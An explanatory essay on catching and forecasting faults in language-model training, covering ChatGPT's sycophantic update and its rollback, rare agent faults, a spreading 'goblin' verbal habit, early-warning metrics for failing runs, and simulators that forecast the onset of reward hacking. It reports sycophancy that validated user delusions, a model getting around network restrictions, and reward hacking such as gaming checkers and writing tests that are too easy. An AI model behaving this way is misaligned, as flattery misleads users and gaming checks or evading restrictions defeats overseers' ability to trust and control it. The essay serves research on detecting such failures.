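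Accounts differ on how clear the experts' warning was. OpenAI says that hands-on testing didn't explicitly identify sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. That version, known internally as HH, had won the user trials because people came back to it more often.

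OpenAI released the update because the user trials were positive and the objections were subjective, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The trials were also weaker evidence than they seemed, because they measured thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just added to the reward. Users who enjoyed being flattered would have raised both the trial ratings and the reward. Return visits are weak evidence for a similar reason. An OpenAI spokesperson says in Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that return visits show ChatGPT is useful, but people may also return for the flattery.

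By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

### Why faults in long tasks take longer to find

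Testing an agent takes as long as its tasks do, which can be hours, whereas a person can read a flattering chat answer in seconds. If training continues during the test, the result applies to a model that is already many updates old. Developers can avoid this by pausing training for each test, but that leaves expensive processors idle.

Rare faults make testing even slower. Claude Mythos Preview got around network restrictions in about 0.01% of its training episodes. A developer would need about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing such an event at least once. If each attempt used 120,000 tokens, as the repair agent's do, testing one version of the model once would take 3.6 billion tokens.

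Training can turn a rare fault into a common one. Suppose a cheating strategy starts in 0.01% of attempts and its odds double every 20 updates. After about 130 updates it reaches 1% of attempts, and someone reading 100 samples would probably see it. About 130 updates later, it reaches half of all attempts. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) shows a similar pattern in a real run, where hacking answers gradually increased until they dominated. By the time developers notice such a fault, they may find it hard to identify the update that started it.

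The delay can span several generations of models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, but this didn't seem alarming. OpenAI found the main cause only after GPT-5.4, when the habit had become much more noticeable. A reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality had favoured answers that mentioned such creatures. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins.

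No test score or training measurement had shown the verbal habit. OpenAI found it by counting the words involved and comparing the rewards for answers with and without them. During training, the habit spread to answers that didn't use the Nerdy personality, and examples of it entered the data for later models. GPT-5.5 had already started training when OpenAI found the cause, so it learned the habit too. A verbal habit is harmless and easy to count, unlike an agent's habit of writing tests that are too easy.

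### How much warning the measurements give

*What Broke & Why* says that most failed runs show signs of trouble 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks. It advises developers to watch entropy, the spread of rewards, KL divergence, the gradient norm and, for agents, the share of outputs that the software can't parse, and to set a limit for each before the run begins. *RAGEN* (2025) supports part of this advice. In its multi-turn agents, the spread of rewards and entropy often became unstable before the average reward fell, but spikes in the gradient norm accompanied collapses that were already irreversible.

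*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results from a systematic test of whether language models and statistical methods can identify failing training runs from their logs. The test used 100 failed runs and 200 similar healthy ones. When the failure was 2% of the planned training away, the best language models ranked a failing run as riskier than a healthy one about three times in four. When it was 10% away, they did so 61% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

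Zhao and colleagues also tested monitors that could stop a run in progress. At a rate of one false alarm for every five healthy runs, the best monitor, apart from a limit on KL divergence, caught 41% of failures. If one run in ten fails, about four out of five alarms from such a monitor would stop a healthy run. The limit on KL divergence did better, but 38 of the 100 runs counted as failures because of their KL divergence.

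These findings are compatible because someone who looks back at a failed run can usually find an early sign, but healthy runs often show similar signs and recover. The logs Zhao and colleagues used may also lack some measurements the handbook recommends. Developers therefore have good reason to save the model and read some samples after an alarm, but the alarm alone is only a weak reason to abandon the run.

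### Forecasting the score

Khatri and colleagues took a different approach and tried to predict how far a healthy run would go. They used more than 400,000 hours of processor time to study reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, and found that scores followed an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here C is the computing used so far, R₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling the score approaches. C_mid is the amount of computing at which the run has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

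In the largest test, the researchers fitted this S-shaped curve to the first 50,000 processor-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model and correctly predicted the score at 100,000 hours. The curve gave a ceiling of 0.645, close to the observed value, while a power law fitted to the same data gave a ceiling of 1.0, a perfect score.

The prediction was easier than doubling the compute suggests, because the fitted curve (C_mid = 10,909, B = 1.70) puts the run at 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 hours and 98% by 100,000. The curve is more useful for comparing training methods, since some improve quickly but level off at a lower score. It works only for stable runs. One version of GRPO became unstable after about 6,000 hours, and a smooth curve can't represent that.

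Later work has found narrower limits on how far ahead a run's score can be forecast. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that the score's ceiling can't be estimated reliably until a run approaches it, and most runs are too short to do so. Early in training, the score rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the computing used. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that forecasts for mathematics were reliable up to twice the computing already observed, but forecasts for coding and planning were less reliable. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) offers an explanation for why the reward curve flattens, which it derives from a simplified model of the training process.

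Zhao and colleagues tested forecasts of scores on public training runs of very mixed quality. Each forecaster saw the first 20% of a run, its settings and its code. Compared with assuming that the score would stay where it was, the best language model reduced the error by 70% for pretraining but only 43% for reinforcement learning, where scores are much noisier. The best curve-fitting method in the main comparison reduced the error by 13% for reinforcement learning.

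All these forecasts predict a measured score, not the true goal. Khatri and colleagues tested their model on 1,000 problems held out from training, but automatic checkers still marked the answers. A trick that gets wrong answers past the checker on training problems would probably work on held-out ones too, so the forecast could accurately predict a score that overstates the model's ability. Their runs with small batches showed a milder version of this problem, with scores on held-out problems still rising after results on separate benchmarks had stalled. They also left agent tasks for future work.

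### Forecasting when cheating will take over

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) predicts reward hacking directly. It defines onset as the first training step at which at least half of the attempts are hacks. In 325 runs on programming problems with two known loopholes, models that cheated more before training didn't always reach onset sooner, and repeated runs with the same settings reached it at different times.

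SimHack simulates training without running the language model. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, a hack or something else. It draws a batch of simulated attempts and adjusts the probabilities using patterns learned from earlier real runs, including how success on one problem changes behaviour on others. Repeating the simulation 100 times gives a range for when hacking is likely to begin.

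Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to predict when hacking would typically begin in eight training set-ups for a model with 4 billion. The predictions were off by 11.3%, while estimates from five real runs of each set-up were off by 23.5% because averages over so few runs are noisy. The simulator also helped to find an order of training problems that allowed 96.6% more training before hacking took over. Ordering problems from easy to hard, a common remedy for sparse rewards, made hacking worse.

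A developer could use such forecasts to choose safer settings before paying for a large run. But SimHack needs earlier runs on the same problems and a detector that recognises each hack, so it can't predict when an undiscovered hack will begin. The results also come from small models and short programming problems. On long agent tasks, the ten reference runs could be expensive, and the detector would have to recognise hacks spread over dozens of steps.
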